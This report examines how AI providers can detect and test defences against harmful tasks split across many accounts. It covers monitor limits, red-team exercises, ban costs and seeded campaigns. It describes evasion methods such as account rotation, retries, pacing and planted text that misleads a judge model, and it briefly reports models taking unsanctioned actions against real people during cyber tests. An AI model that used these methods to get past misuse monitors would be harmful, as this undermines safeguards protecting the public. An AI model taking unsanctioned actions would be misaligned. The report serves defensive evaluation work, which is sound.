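These results also show that a provider can't estimate its real recall by reducing a simulated figure by a standard percentage. Adding real traffic eliminated all of one detector's catches, about two-thirds of another's and almost none of the third's. Even the lower figures didn't measure recall against real attackers, because Lincoln Laboratory had still chosen the attacks and how often each occurred.

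## What if the provider cannot tell which accounts belong together?

If someone spreads a campaign over accounts with nothing in common and combines the answers on their own computer, the provider may be unable to tell that the accounts belong together. More realistic traffic would improve a simulation of this, but it wouldn't supply the evidence missing from the provider's records. The Johns Hopkins study of unlinkable identities shows how much protection is still possible when accounts can't be linked.

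### Linked accounts and pooled answers

Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways of grouping the same requests. A *linkable group* is a set of requests that the provider can connect, for example through an account, a payment card or an internet address. An *access coalition* is one person, or several people working together, who can combine the answers they receive.

In the spice-cake example, accounts A, B and C serve one coalition because one person collects all six answers. If the provider can't connect the accounts, though, they are three linkable groups. Conversely, if two flatmates share an account and never discuss baking, one linkable group serves two coalitions, and a monitor that adds their questions together could flag an attack that neither of them is making.

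The harm depends on what accounts working together obtain, but a monitor can combine evidence only across groups it can observe. The cross-account monitors tested in mass traffic combine evidence across similar requests, which may come from one attacker or from many unrelated users.

### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose a provider's log contains three questions from account A, two from B and one from C, and nothing else about the recipe. One person might hold all three accounts and reconstruct the cake recipe, or three strangers might hold one account each, with none of them getting the whole recipe. Every text, time stamp, address and account label would be the same in both cases.

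Any monitor makes the same decisions on both logs, as long as any random numbers it uses are also the same. The first request is identical in the two worlds, so the monitor's first decision is too. The second request then arrives with an identical history, including that first decision, so the second decision is also the same, and so on to the end. If the monitor allows all six questions, the attack succeeds in the first world, but there was no attack in the second. The attack success rate therefore depends on a fact that the log doesn't record, so it can't be calculated from the log alone.

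A better model wouldn't help, because embeddings, suspicion scores, summaries and even the model's draft answers all derive from the requests, which are the same in both worlds. Sun and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any signal the provider computes from its records without independent information about who pools the answers. A monitor that blocks everything keeps the attack success rate at zero in both worlds, but it still can't tell the two apart.

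This proof shows that both worlds are possible, but not that they are equally likely. Three strangers are unlikely to ask for complementary parts of one secret recipe on the same afternoon, so a provider could reasonably infer that the accounts are probably connected. But that inference depends on an assumption about how often strangers ask complementary questions, which the provider can't check because its logs don't record who combined the answers.

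### The price of stopping attacks blindly

A provider can still stop attacks that it can't identify, by refusing pieces that the attacks need. The cost falls on honest users who want the same pieces. For an attacker who asks for each piece once, Sun and colleagues derive the best trade-off that any monitor can achieve:

$$\text{ASR} = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{B}{D}\right)$$

ASR is the attack success rate on the task that the monitor protects least well. $B$ is the expected number of matched benign requests that the monitor blocks during a campaign, and $D$ is the smallest number it can block and still stop every task.

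Withholding one piece is enough to stop a task, so the monitor should withhold the piece that the fewest honest people want. Suppose ten bakers ask about the glaze and at least thirty ask about each of the other pieces. The attacker's question about the glaze is then one of eleven that the monitor can't tell apart. If it blocks the attacker's question with probability one half, it must block each baker's question with the same probability. That blocks five honest requests on average. Stopping the attack for certain means blocking all ten, so this task adds 10 to $D$.

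A monitor can reach the limit by making a single random choice. With probability $B/D$ it blocks every request for the cheapest piece of every task, and otherwise it blocks nothing. In the cake case, with $B=5$ and $D=10$, half of the attacks succeed on average.

The formula depends on several assumptions. The attacker has one attempt at each piece and no other way to get it. No benign request counts towards more than one piece or task. The monitor identifies exactly which piece each request would provide and has reliable figures for how popular the pieces are. Above all, nothing in the provider's records distinguishes the attacker's request from the matched benign ones, a condition Sun and colleagues call *role exchangeability*. Real monitors make mistakes about what a request provides, so they can only do worse under the same conditions.

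In the study's main dataset, $D$ is 1,998 and there are 11,393 matched benign requests. Stopping every attack therefore means blocking 1,998 / 11,393, or 17.54%, of them. If the provider limits itself to 1%, $B$ is about 114, and

$$\text{ASR} = 1-\frac{113.93}{1{,}998} \approx 94.3\%$$

The tasks average four pieces each. If all pieces were equally popular, stopping every task would mean refusing about one matched request in four (91 out of 365). The actual share is lower because the monitor can choose to refuse less popular pieces. This share doesn't depend on the size of the service, since ten times as many honest requests for every piece would also make $D$ ten times as large.

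The 94.3% figure applies to a monitor that protects every task equally. A provider that only wants to stop as many tasks as possible can start with those that require blocking the fewest benign requests. It could then stop a quarter of the tasks by blocking 2.23% of the matched benign requests, and half by blocking 5.76%. Equal protection at those levels would require blocking about 4.4% and 8.8%. The provider blocks fewer benign requests because it leaves the tasks with the most popular pieces unprotected.

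### When account history helps

The trade-off improves a lot if the monitor can recognise honest users. Suppose all the honest questions about glaze come from one long-standing cookery school account, while the attacker uses a new one. The monitor can block the first question about glaze from any unfamiliar account and allow later questions from accounts it recognises. This stops the attacker from getting an answer about glaze, and the school misses only one.

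In the dataset, an arrangement of this kind lets a monitor stop every single-attempt attack while blocking about 0.80% of matched benign requests, or one honest request for each of the 91 tasks. If the requests stay the same but every honest baker also arrives through a new account, the same rule blocks every one of these bakers, and the share of benign requests blocked returns to 17.54%.

Sun and colleagues also drew 800 random arrangements between these extremes. With a 1% limit on blocked matched requests, the median attack success rate was 80.24%, and the middle 90% of arrangements ranged from about 36% to 91%. So a tester can make the same monitor look useful or nearly useless by changing how benign requests are spread across accounts. A tester who creates a new account for every benign request has chosen the hardest case, perhaps without realising it. The favourable case also assumes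 that the attacker has no established accounts.

### Ten policies on 91 tasks

To test actual monitors, Sun and colleagues needed tasks that an attacker would have a reason to split. They began with 500 synthetic programming tasks, each with an unauthorised purpose, and ran the code only in a local sandbox. They used nine tasks to develop the procedure and screened the other 491. They kept a task if it met three conditions:

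- Two commercial models refused the whole task.
- A local model without refusal training could not complete it alone.
- Answers to separate requests passed automatic tests, both individually and when combined.

Of the 491 tasks, 262 qualified. The researchers then had models write requests for the same pieces in innocent settings and kept those whose answers passed the same tests. The main dataset contains the 91 tasks that had at least ten of these matched requests for every piece, with 365 pieces in all. Another 1.5 million ordinary requests, mostly from real ChatGPT conversations, served as unrelated background.

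The researchers chose each monitor's threshold on one set of task families, keeping to their limits of 1% for matched requests and 0.5% for background requests. They then tested that threshold on 20 other families of a similar kind and on 11 that were more unusual. All the results below stay within the background limit, so whether a result is acceptable depends only on the limit for matched requests.

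| Policy | Attacks that succeed, similar tasks | Matched requests blocked | Attacks that succeed, new tasks | Matched requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word patterns | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a single-request filter | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters of similar requests, read by a judge model | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
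| Running summary, read by a judge model | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Earlier requests and task descriptions, read by a judge model | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Neutral descriptions of past requests, read by a judge model | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact ledger of pieces, all users together | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

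No policy in the table both meets the limits and stops many attacks. Several monitors block nothing because the calibration found no useful threshold within the limits. On the new tasks, the running summary stops nearly every attack, but it also refuses about two-thirds of the honest people who want the same pieces.

Badly chosen thresholds explain only part of this failure. The researchers also selected thresholds directly on the new tasks, which no provider could do in advance. Even then, the best monitor within the 1% limit let 96.29% of attacks succeed. With a 10% limit, 60.25% succeeded, and stopping every attack meant blocking 65.40% of matched requests.

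The exact ledger shows the problem most clearly. The researchers specified which piece each request would provide, so the ledger made no recognition errors. When it added up pieces across all users, it stopped every attack but also blocked 22.3% of matched requests. With a separate total for each account, it blocked no honest requests, but attackers who used fresh accounts always succeeded. A reference monitor that also received the true destination of every answer stopped every attack without blocking anyone else.

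The four monitors with judge models could probably do better than they did here, because to keep costs down they all used a small model with 2 billion parameters, which read only the beginning of each request. Their scores are therefore little evidence of how well the best monitor a provider could build would do, whereas the ledger and the formula don't depend on the quality of a judge.

These tests also show why matched benign requests should be required. Five of the eight scoring methods separated pieces of attacks from ordinary background with an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99, so they would have looked excellent in a test with only that background. The 2026 agent study by Brown and colleagues used ordinary coding and chat records as its background, so it can't show whether the monitor would have flagged harmless users who wanted the same help as the attacker.

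### The effect of retries

All the limits so far apply to an attacker who gets one attempt at each piece. The next table gives attack success rates when the attacker can try again after a block. The first two rows are for ideal monitors that block at most 1% of matched requests, and the last two are for tested monitors in a favourable setting.

| Case | One attempt | Two attempts | Five attempts | Sixteen attempts |
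|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable honest groups | 0% | 37.09% | – | 92.10% |
| Random groups, median | 80.24% | – | – | 98.75% |
| Word patterns | 8.75% | 98.75% | 100% | – |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 0% | 98.88% | 100% | – |

In a separate experiment with one attempt per piece, an attacker who had learned from earlier allow and block decisions succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who hadn't. The provider learns much less from the same decisions, because it can't tell whether a block stopped an attacker or an honest customer.

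The harm from retries partly depends on how a provider counts its mistakes. The first two rows count every blocked request, so an honest person who tries five times can add five errors. If the provider instead counts one error for each honest person who never gets an answer, an ideal monitor can refuse all of that person's attempts, and the attacker's too, while adding only one error. The lowest achievable attack success rate then doesn't change with the number of attempts. In the main dataset, that rate would be 94.3% if the provider permanently turned away 1% of honest users.

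### How far the result reaches

The 17.54% and 94.3% describe a constructed dataset, not any provider's customers. Each piece has 10 to 53 matched requests, which reflects how many versions the researchers generated and verified, not how many people want that piece. A real attack might need a piece that hardly anyone else asks for, and a provider could block it with almost no effect on other users. The dataset can't show how common such attacks are, because every piece in it has at least ten matched requests. All the tasks also involve programming, and fields such as biology might be quite different.

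The experiments don't test whether real attackers are indistinguishable from honest users either, because the researchers rotated which request served as the attack. Across 1,381 threshold settings on the new tasks, monitors blocked attack requests a median of 1.03 times as often as matched requests, which mostly confirms that the rotation worked. Real attackers might stand out by their timing, habits or unusual combination of interests, and a provider could use any such difference.

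The 1% limit is also a policy choice. In one of the study's traffic mixes, matched requests made up 0.061% of benign traffic, so a ledger that blocked a quarter of them would interrupt about 0.016% of all benign requests. A provider might well accept that rate to prevent a catastrophe, although the honest users who need the blocked pieces would still lose a quarter of their answers.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) provides some evidence from more natural traffic. The attacker uses 50 accounts to collect training data for a copy of the model, and each account sends about as many questions as an ordinary user. Khilar hid these accounts among real ChatGPT users and built monitors that look each week for groups of accounts whose topics shift together. On 17 weeks of traffic not used to design the monitors, three versions caught campaigns built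 from a ready-made question collection in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that judged one account at a time had caught almost none.

This doesn't contradict the Johns Hopkins theorem, because those campaigns did look different from ordinary users. Khilar also derives a limit for campaigns that don't. Suppose an innocent group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a given week with probability $\pi$, and the provider accepts false alarms in a share $\alpha$ of weeks. Then

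$$\text{detection rate} \leq \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

If $\alpha$ is 1% and innocent lookalikes appear in 20% of weeks, no monitor can catch more than 5% of such campaigns. If they appear in fewer than 1% of weeks, the formula sets no limit. The two-worlds problem is most serious where innocent lookalikes are common, and a provider would need to study its own traffic to find out how common they are.

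The favourable results in Khilar's study may not carry over to a large provider. The attacker's accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in the main tests. At shares of 2.5% or less, no monitor combined good detection with an acceptable false-alarm rate. When campaigns closely resembled users' ordinary questions, the three monitors caught them in at most 4% of weeks. One monitor was set off in about 80% of weeks by innocent groups working through a public maths test from three or ten accounts, as often as by a real campaign. The campaigns sent about 1,640 questions a week, while a Johns Hopkins task needs about four. An attacker with a small task would therefore leave far less evidence.

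### Evidence from outside the requests

A provider can escape the two-worlds problem by obtaining evidence that differs between the worlds, or by changing what an attacker can do with the answers. The most obvious way is to establish reliable identity. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a proof by Douceur that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, a system can't prevent *Sybil attacks*, in which one party uses many false identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. An authority could issue one credential to each person, but *Clear Human Web* (2026) points out that it would be hard to establish an authority that users everywhere trust, and that demands for sensitive information drive people away.

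*STAR* (2026) reviews cryptographic methods that let users prove they have stayed below a permitted number of visits while remaining anonymous. Such a limit could make account rotation much harder if each person could get only one credential. But even perfect identity checks establish only who holds an account, so they would not reveal that six friends had each asked one question about the cake under their real names and pooled the answers.

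Requiring payment can help a provider link accounts, or it can make new ones expensive. In the Johns Hopkins tests on new tasks, attackers who could make five attempts at each piece of a task used an average of 3.5 to 5.4 accounts per task, depending on the monitor. At $20 an account, that would cost about $70 to $110. This might discourage a prankster, but not someone after a valuable result. The price would matter much more to a campaign that needs thousands of accounts.

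Linking even some of the accounts may be useful. When Khilar started from 30% of a campaign's accounts, a search for similar behaviour recovered 96% to 100% of all its accounts. The search relied on the campaign's true size and on thresholds chosen with hindsight, so a provider should expect to recover fewer. A few accounts linked by a shared payment card could still give investigators a good starting point.

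A provider can also run an experiment to get new evidence. Khilar simulated one in which the provider slows down a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checks whether the group's work moves to other accounts. The method caught every simulated campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged legitimate teams with backup accounts in 82% to 98% of trials. With weekly changes, the experiment would take about three months.

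Controlling outputs can limit what an attacker gains even if the accounts remain unlinked. If generated code can run only in the provider's sandbox, an attacker can't simply take the pieces elsewhere and combine them. Filtering the model's answers may also make each piece less useful. A test of these controls should measure whether the attacker can complete the task, since counting flagged accounts would miss most of the benefit.

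*Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026) recommends that evaluations state the scope over which a monitor combines requests and that they test evasion across accounts and providers. They should also state what evidence connects the requests and how reliable it is. Suppose a tester gives a monitor the true owner of every account, and it catches 95% of campaigns. If the provider's identity checks would connect all the relevant accounts in only 60% of campaigns, and the monitor catches none of the others, its recall in deployment would be 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. Rerunning the same campaigns without the ownership labels would show how much of the 95% depends on them.

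## How can red teams test a system that remembers and bans?

A simulated attacker usually follows a prewritten plan, but red team members can change their approach after a refusal, open a new account after a ban, or give up. Their choice largely determines whether a ban stops a campaign or only delays it.

Adapting also makes attackers more successful. In a side experiment for the 2026 agent study, Brown and colleagues had a weak model split security exercises into pieces and pass them to a stronger model within one conversation. The pair solved 28% of the exercises when the weak model chose all the pieces in advance, and 64% when it chose each piece after seeing the previous answer. Replaying a campaign with fixed pieces may therefore underestimate what a live attacker could do.

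An ordinary red-team exercise doesn't test most of a system that remembers and bans. Suppose a provider asks a tester to get the secret cake recipe. It gives the tester one approved account and a week, and tells its enforcement staff to leave the account alone. If the tester gets all six answers, the provider learns that its model and filters let the questions through, but not whether it would have banned the account after the third answer, recognised the same person on a second account, or noticed someone who spread the questions over two months.

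These conditions distort the result in opposite directions. Exempting testers from bans makes attackers look too successful. Suppose each attempt to get past the model's refusals has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. A tester who can make 100 attempts without being banned has a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who has only four accounts and loses one after every five failures gets at most 20 attempts, which lowers the chance to 18%. The single account and the deadline make attackers look too weak, because they rule out account rotation and pacing. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

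### What outside testers could attack

OpenAI assesses cyber misuse of its Astra model at the level of whole campaigns, and its system card lists repeated attempts and hijacked accounts of trusted customers among the threats. But for the jailbreak results in the card, OpenAI attacked the model directly, without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround it in production. In one test, an automated attacker had a budget of attempts, and the model passed only if it withstood all of them. This test accounts for persistent attackers, but presumably the attacker never lost an account after a failed attempt.

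The card also says that SecureBio, an outside non-profit that studies biological risks, measured Astra's abilities with OpenAI's production classifiers switched off. This makes sense for testing what a model can do, since blocks would hide some of its abilities. SecureBio also examined two versions with safeguards. Irregular, a security company, ran its attacks in sandboxes without access to the public internet. The card doesn't mention account bans when it describes these outside tests.

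The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has had deeper access. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it tested the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent using model versions that don't refuse requests, could read the safety monitor's reasoning, and found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. This access helps testers find flaws in a filter quickly, but it doesn't show what would have happened to an ordinary customer's account during the search.

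In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An automated search probably needs many attempts, so whether the technique works outside a test could depend on how a provider reacts to the early failures. The Institute's other red-team posts from 2026 deal mainly with companies' internal monitors and the behaviour of models. None of their titles refers to bans or to attackers who return after one.

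Switching off classifiers for a test is a documented exemption. A report with no mention of bans is much weaker evidence that testers were exempt from them, because testers may have lost accounts without anyone writing it down. Red teams could settle this in one sentence by reporting whether the provider could ban them, how many accounts they lost, and how they got new ones.

### Two months against a monitor with a memory

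Brown and colleagues ran a longer test of their cross-account monitor, which groups similar requests from all users. Over two months, six people made more than 100,000 attacks on successive versions of it, in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They tried to complete security exercises that GPT-5.2 could solve and weaker models generally couldn't, so a success would show how much access to the stronger model helped.

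The testers had far more information than a customer would. A dashboard showed them each request's suspicion score, its assigned group, and whether the monitor would block it. They could run sessions side by side, start again under a new ID, and wipe the monitor's memory of their earlier attempts. This let them test the grouping and the memory as well as the refusals.

The testers settled on four kinds of attack. In one, they planted text meant to mislead the language model that reads the evidence, and the monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions, or 82%. It also caught all 29 sessions in which a tester split a task within one conversation. There are no such counts for jailbreaks that present harmful work as ordinary work, or for attacks spread over sessions and accounts, which Brown and colleagues designed the monitor to catch. The two kinds with counts make up 673 sessions, less than a quarter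 of the total.

A campaign can also span many sessions. If each session with planted text has an 18% chance of escaping, independently of the others, a tester who runs ten such sessions has an 86% chance that at least one escapes. The attack in a session that escapes may still fail for other reasons.

For attack types without counts, the study offers indirect evidence. The monitor flagged these attacks more often as related activity built up in other sessions, whereas more activity within a single conversation helped only at the start. Brown and colleagues were surprised to see the same pattern for ordinary jailbreaks. Testers had reused variants of the same jailbreak under new IDs, and the monitor could process the variants together. However, sessions with a lot of related history tend to come late in an exercise, when testers may be trying different things. Switching off the memory for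 a random half of the sessions would show how much of the increase the memory caused.

The exercise exposed two weaknesses. Superficial changes to the pieces of an attack could scatter them over neighbouring groups, so it took longer for any group to hold enough evidence for review. Ambiguous requests could also stay in a group's memory too long and cause false alarms. In the final version, the monitor compares each request with several related groups, removes duplicates and passes on only the most suspicious items.

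Finding and repairing such faults may be the most valuable result of the exercise. But the repairs respond to the methods that the six testers used, and the study didn't test the final version with people who hadn't helped improve it.

### Six people with 1,159 user IDs

Each tester used about 193 IDs on average. A new ID gives an attacker a clean record, but not new habits, skills or ideas. A tester who never thinks of waiting a month between requests won't try it under any ID.

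Statisticians have a formula for how much information such repeated observations contain:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the number of sessions, $m$ is the number per person, and $\rho$ measures how similar the results of one person's sessions are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. Suppose the six testers contributed equally to the 644 sessions with planted text. If $\rho$ is 0.1, those sessions carry as much information as about 55 independent ones, and if it is 0.5, about 12. Brown and colleagues don't report results by tester, so $\rho$ is unknown.

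The paper also credits some of its own authors as red-teamers. They may have attacked the monitor as hard as anyone could, but they shared the builders' understanding of how it works and probably their idea of what counts as an interesting attack.

Other features of the exercise make its results hard to apply to a real service. The testers had free IDs, a full view of the monitor and the power to erase its memory, all of which helped them. But they could work in isolated copies of the system, where their attempts may have been easier to find than among thousands of strangers' requests. They also had to develop their attacks on the monitor itself, which left it with failed attempts to match against, as in the TwinGate tests.

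The monitor refused requests, but a tester could replace anything lost to a refusal by getting a new ID. The exercise was therefore a much more thorough test of remembering than of banning.

### What a ban costs the attacker

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) give developers five steps for evaluating their safeguards. A developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence is good enough. The Institute also wants third parties to gather or assess some of the evidence.

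A developer's safeguards can include *access safeguards*, which keep attackers out of the system entirely, and *maintenance safeguards*, which keep the other protections effective over time. Bans and identity checks fit the description of access safeguards, so a developer that relies on them but tests only refusals has no test evidence that they work.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could fill it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example concerns an invented developer and *novices*, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

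Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps toward a particular harm. Red team members then try to get useful answers to them. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the answer from a version of the model without safeguards. Each tester's results give a curve of the number of requests answered against the time spent evading safeguards.

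Other researchers already measure effort. The AI Security Institute reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, though it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Effort should therefore be measured against a fixed goal, and measurements for a campaign should also include lost accounts.

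Clymer and colleagues measure the effect of bans separately. Testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for holes, and their results vary more. In the main test, the developer therefore lets them keep their accounts, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A different team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that testers can't use. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) gives a practical reason for this separation: testing all safeguards at once is often difficult.

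The combined time goes into a risk model. If $r$ is the number of requests an attacker needs answered, $Q$ is the number they would make per day without safeguards, and $E(r)$ is the extra time spent on evasion, then

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

In words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success as before, but later. The expected annual harm is

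$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)f_T(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ is the damage from a success, $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$, and $f_T(t)$ describes how long people persist. The model then subtracts the harm that would have occurred without the AI system.

Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and would make five requests a day, so they would need 20 days with an unprotected model. Anyone who gets all 100 answers has a 10% chance of causing the harm, and nobody succeeds with fewer. In the main test, evasion takes 16 extra days and would have led to 12 bans. The table uses invented figures for how many people persist.

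| Safeguards | Days needed | People who persist that long | Chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50% | 5% |
| Filters only | 36 | 20% | 2% |
| Filters, and bans that each cost two hours | 37 | 19% | 1.9% |
| Filters, and bans that each cost two days | 60 | 5% | 0.5% |

The bans reduce the risk to a quarter of its level with filters alone if a banned user needs two days to return, but they hardly reduce it if a reseller can supply a new account in two hours. The smaller test of identity checks could therefore matter as much as the main one. Brown and colleagues suggest in their 2025 benchmark paper that providers strengthen identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts harder to get. Price alone may not be enough of a barrier, since a novice with $30,000 could buy 1,500 accounts at $20 each, more than all the IDs in the six-person exercise.

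### Where the calculation could go wrong

Adding a fixed penalty for each ban is reasonable if every return is equally hard. A system that remembers could make each return harder, for example by recognising an old payment card. If the first return took two days and each later one took two days longer than the last, 12 bans would delay an attacker by 156 days, instead of 24 under a fixed two-day penalty. Alternatively, attackers might learn what triggers a ban and lose only three accounts. A test in which nobody actually loses an account would not show either effect.

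A tester who continues on the same account after a ban also keeps its record, and may collect later bans faster than a real attacker would. A real attacker who returns on a fresh account has a clean history, at least until the provider links it to the old one. The invented developer's safeguards respond to repeated suspicious requests from one account but don't include a cross-account monitor, so the developer's evaluation would need another component to cover the attacks in this report.

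Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that attackers send the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. This fits task splitting poorly, because the attacker changes the requests specifically to get past the safeguards.

Another assumption is that attempts are independent, but one reseller or one widely shared jailbreak could help every attacker at once. In an example simulation, the researchers let a universal jailbreak suddenly defeat all safeguards and found that the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that responded within a month would be in time. That result depends on an attack taking a long time, and the researchers accept that such a safety case is difficult to make when a few requests can cause serious harm.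 The tasks in the Johns Hopkins study of unlinkable accounts needed only about four pieces each.

The argument also depends on the testers' skill. Clymer and colleagues require testers to be more competent on average than novices, and would recruit both contractors with a record of evading safeguards and participants in a public bounty programme. That seems sensible for finding jailbreaks, but running a campaign over many accounts takes other skills, such as keeping identities separate and waiting patiently, and a jailbreak expert may be a beginner at these. A provider could also recruit people who have investigated payment fraud or fake accounts.

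Contractors in the example get a wage and a bonus for raising the estimated risk, while bounty participants earn money only for requests they get answered. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the rest and avoids testers who own shares in the company. These rules reward effort but may not encourage long campaigns. If a three-month campaign earns the same bonus as a jailbreak found in an afternoon, testers will probably look for jailbreaks. Dropping the slowest performers could also remove people with unusual methods, although the researchers want a diverse team.

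Testers should have at least the same resources as the attackers, including other AI models, a cash budget and access to black markets for jailbreaks. They still can't lawfully use stolen identities, so any estimate of what a ban costs an attacker depends partly on an expert's guess. Reporting the risk for several plausible costs, as in the table above, is better than choosing one. The fastest team is sometimes a better comparison than the average tester, because if it finds a method that it could sell or publish, other attackers could soon be just as fast.

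None of this covers well-funded groups, because the $30,000 limit excludes them. The companies that distilled Claude's answers, for example, used hundreds or thousands of accounts.

### A test of whole campaigns

A more direct test would let the provider ban the red team. Several independent teams would pursue the same goal, one that is harmless to achieve and that a computer can check. Each team would have its own budget and open accounts the way customers do. When the provider banned an account, the team would have to pay for another. Teams could keep any unspent money, which would give them a reason to avoid bans.

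The number of teams matters more than the number of accounts. Six people working for about nine weeks put in about 54 person-weeks, enough for 18 one-person teams to work three weeks each. Each team could spread its work over three months, because pacing an attack is mostly waiting. If a monitor keeps 30 days of activity, a shorter exercise can't show whether an attacker could wait for the evidence to expire.

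Teams should not share methods until the end. Some could start with only public information, while others get the full view that the testers in the agent study had. The organisers could randomly assign teams account budgets, from perhaps $100 to $10,000, and report how often teams succeed at each level. If success hardly rises with the budget, the cost of accounts isn't what limits attackers.

The organisers could randomly assign some teams to a version of the service without the cross-session monitor to find out what it contributes. They should also hire honest participants who need the same capabilities for legitimate work. These participants would supply matched benign requests, and the organisers could count how many of them lose their accounts.

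Every team would keep its own log of each attempt, including abandoned and unflagged ones. The log has to record which version of the safeguards was in use. Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI fixed two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of a report from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, so a three-month test would probably span several versions. Such repairs are part of the defence, but combining results from before and after them would not describe any version that was actually in use.

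The score should reflect what the attackers achieved, as the following invented results for the cake recipe illustrate.

| Team | First alarm | What happened next | Answers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After the second answer | The provider banned every account and the team ran out of money | 2 of 6 |
| 2 | After the first answer | The provider banned one account and the team finished on others | 6 of 6 |
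| 3 | Never | The team finished undisturbed | 6 of 6 |

If any alarm counts as detection, the monitor caught two of the three campaigns, but the provider stopped only one of them. If the organisers report only the harm done before the first alarm, team 2 will still look like an early catch, so they should also record the harm done before the provider shut out the whole team.

Red teams need to decide beforehand how much a partial result is worth. Five-sixths of a stolen customer database is almost as bad as all of it, but a cake recipe with a sixth missing may be nearly useless.

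### Seeded campaigns in live traffic

A provider's staff usually know when a red-team exercise is running and may pay closer attention during it. A seeded campaign avoids this because it runs in live traffic through accounts that look like any other customer's.

A red team can test nearly the whole chain, from the first record to the attacker's return, by running simulated campaigns. Suppose it runs 40. The provider's monitor raises an alarm on 30, reviewers confirm 24 of those, and investigators find every account in 15 of the confirmed campaigns. In 9 of those 15, the testers fail to get back in within a month. The monitor's recall is 75%, but the provider kept out only 9 of the 40 attackers, or 22.5%. The counts at each step show where the other 31 got through.

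Reviewers should agree to such tests in advance, without knowing which cases are seeded or when they will arrive. The results shouldn't be used secretly to measure individual performance. Seeds should also be rare compared with genuine cases, because a team that normally handles ten real attacks a week and then gets 40 planted ones will mostly practise on the planted ones.

Containment is difficult because a seeded campaign has to look dangerous to the monitor but be harmless if it succeeds. For hacking, testers can attack a practice system that belongs to the provider. For dangerous information, the provider could divert the model's answers into sealed storage before anyone reads them, although testers then couldn't adapt their next requests to those answers.

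The model's own actions also need limits, because a seeded agent with internet access could cause the harm the test is supposed to prevent. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that models from both companies took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during the AI Security Institute's cyber tests. The Institute changed its evaluation procedures as a result.

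A small group outside the detection team should keep the list of seeded accounts. The accounts need varied ages, payment methods and connections, or the monitor may learn to recognise the provider's own payment cards instead of an attack. Someone with the list also has to stop the provider from reporting a seeded account to the police or warning another company about it.

Afterwards, the provider has to remove the campaign from its systems. Seeded requests left in a cross-account monitor's memory could make similar requests from innocent users look more suspicious, as ambiguous requests did in the two-month exercise. The provider should delete seeded accounts and payment details from its lists of known attackers, keep them out of its misuse statistics and label them correctly in training data. If investigators wrongly connected real customers to the campaign, the provider should restore their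 accounts and count them as false positives.

A seeded campaign still represents only attackers that someone thought to imitate, so, as with simulated attacks, people who didn't build the monitor should write it.

### Who can run which test

The table below summarises what each side could do.

| Test | Provider alone | Outsiders with the provider's agreement | Outsiders alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a copy of the monitor | Yes | Yes, if they receive a copy or access to one | Only for published monitors |
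| Campaign with real bans | Yes, but its own staff aren't independent | Yes, as separate teams | Small trials, probably in breach of the terms of use |
| Cost of returning after a ban | Yes | Yes | Partly, from the prices of accounts |
| Seeded campaign | Yes | They can write the campaigns and keep the list | No |

Outside testers who have no agreement with the provider can count the answers they receive and the accounts they lose. They can't tell whether an account stayed open because the monitor missed it or because a reviewer was still watching it, and they can't check other users' logs for people who were wrongly flagged. The provider could also mistake their tests for a real attack.

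Providers have reasons to limit deeper access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls for a shared framework that would allow outside testing while protecting models against theft, manipulation and use as weapons. Detailed knowledge of a monitor is also sensitive because it would help an attacker avoid detection.

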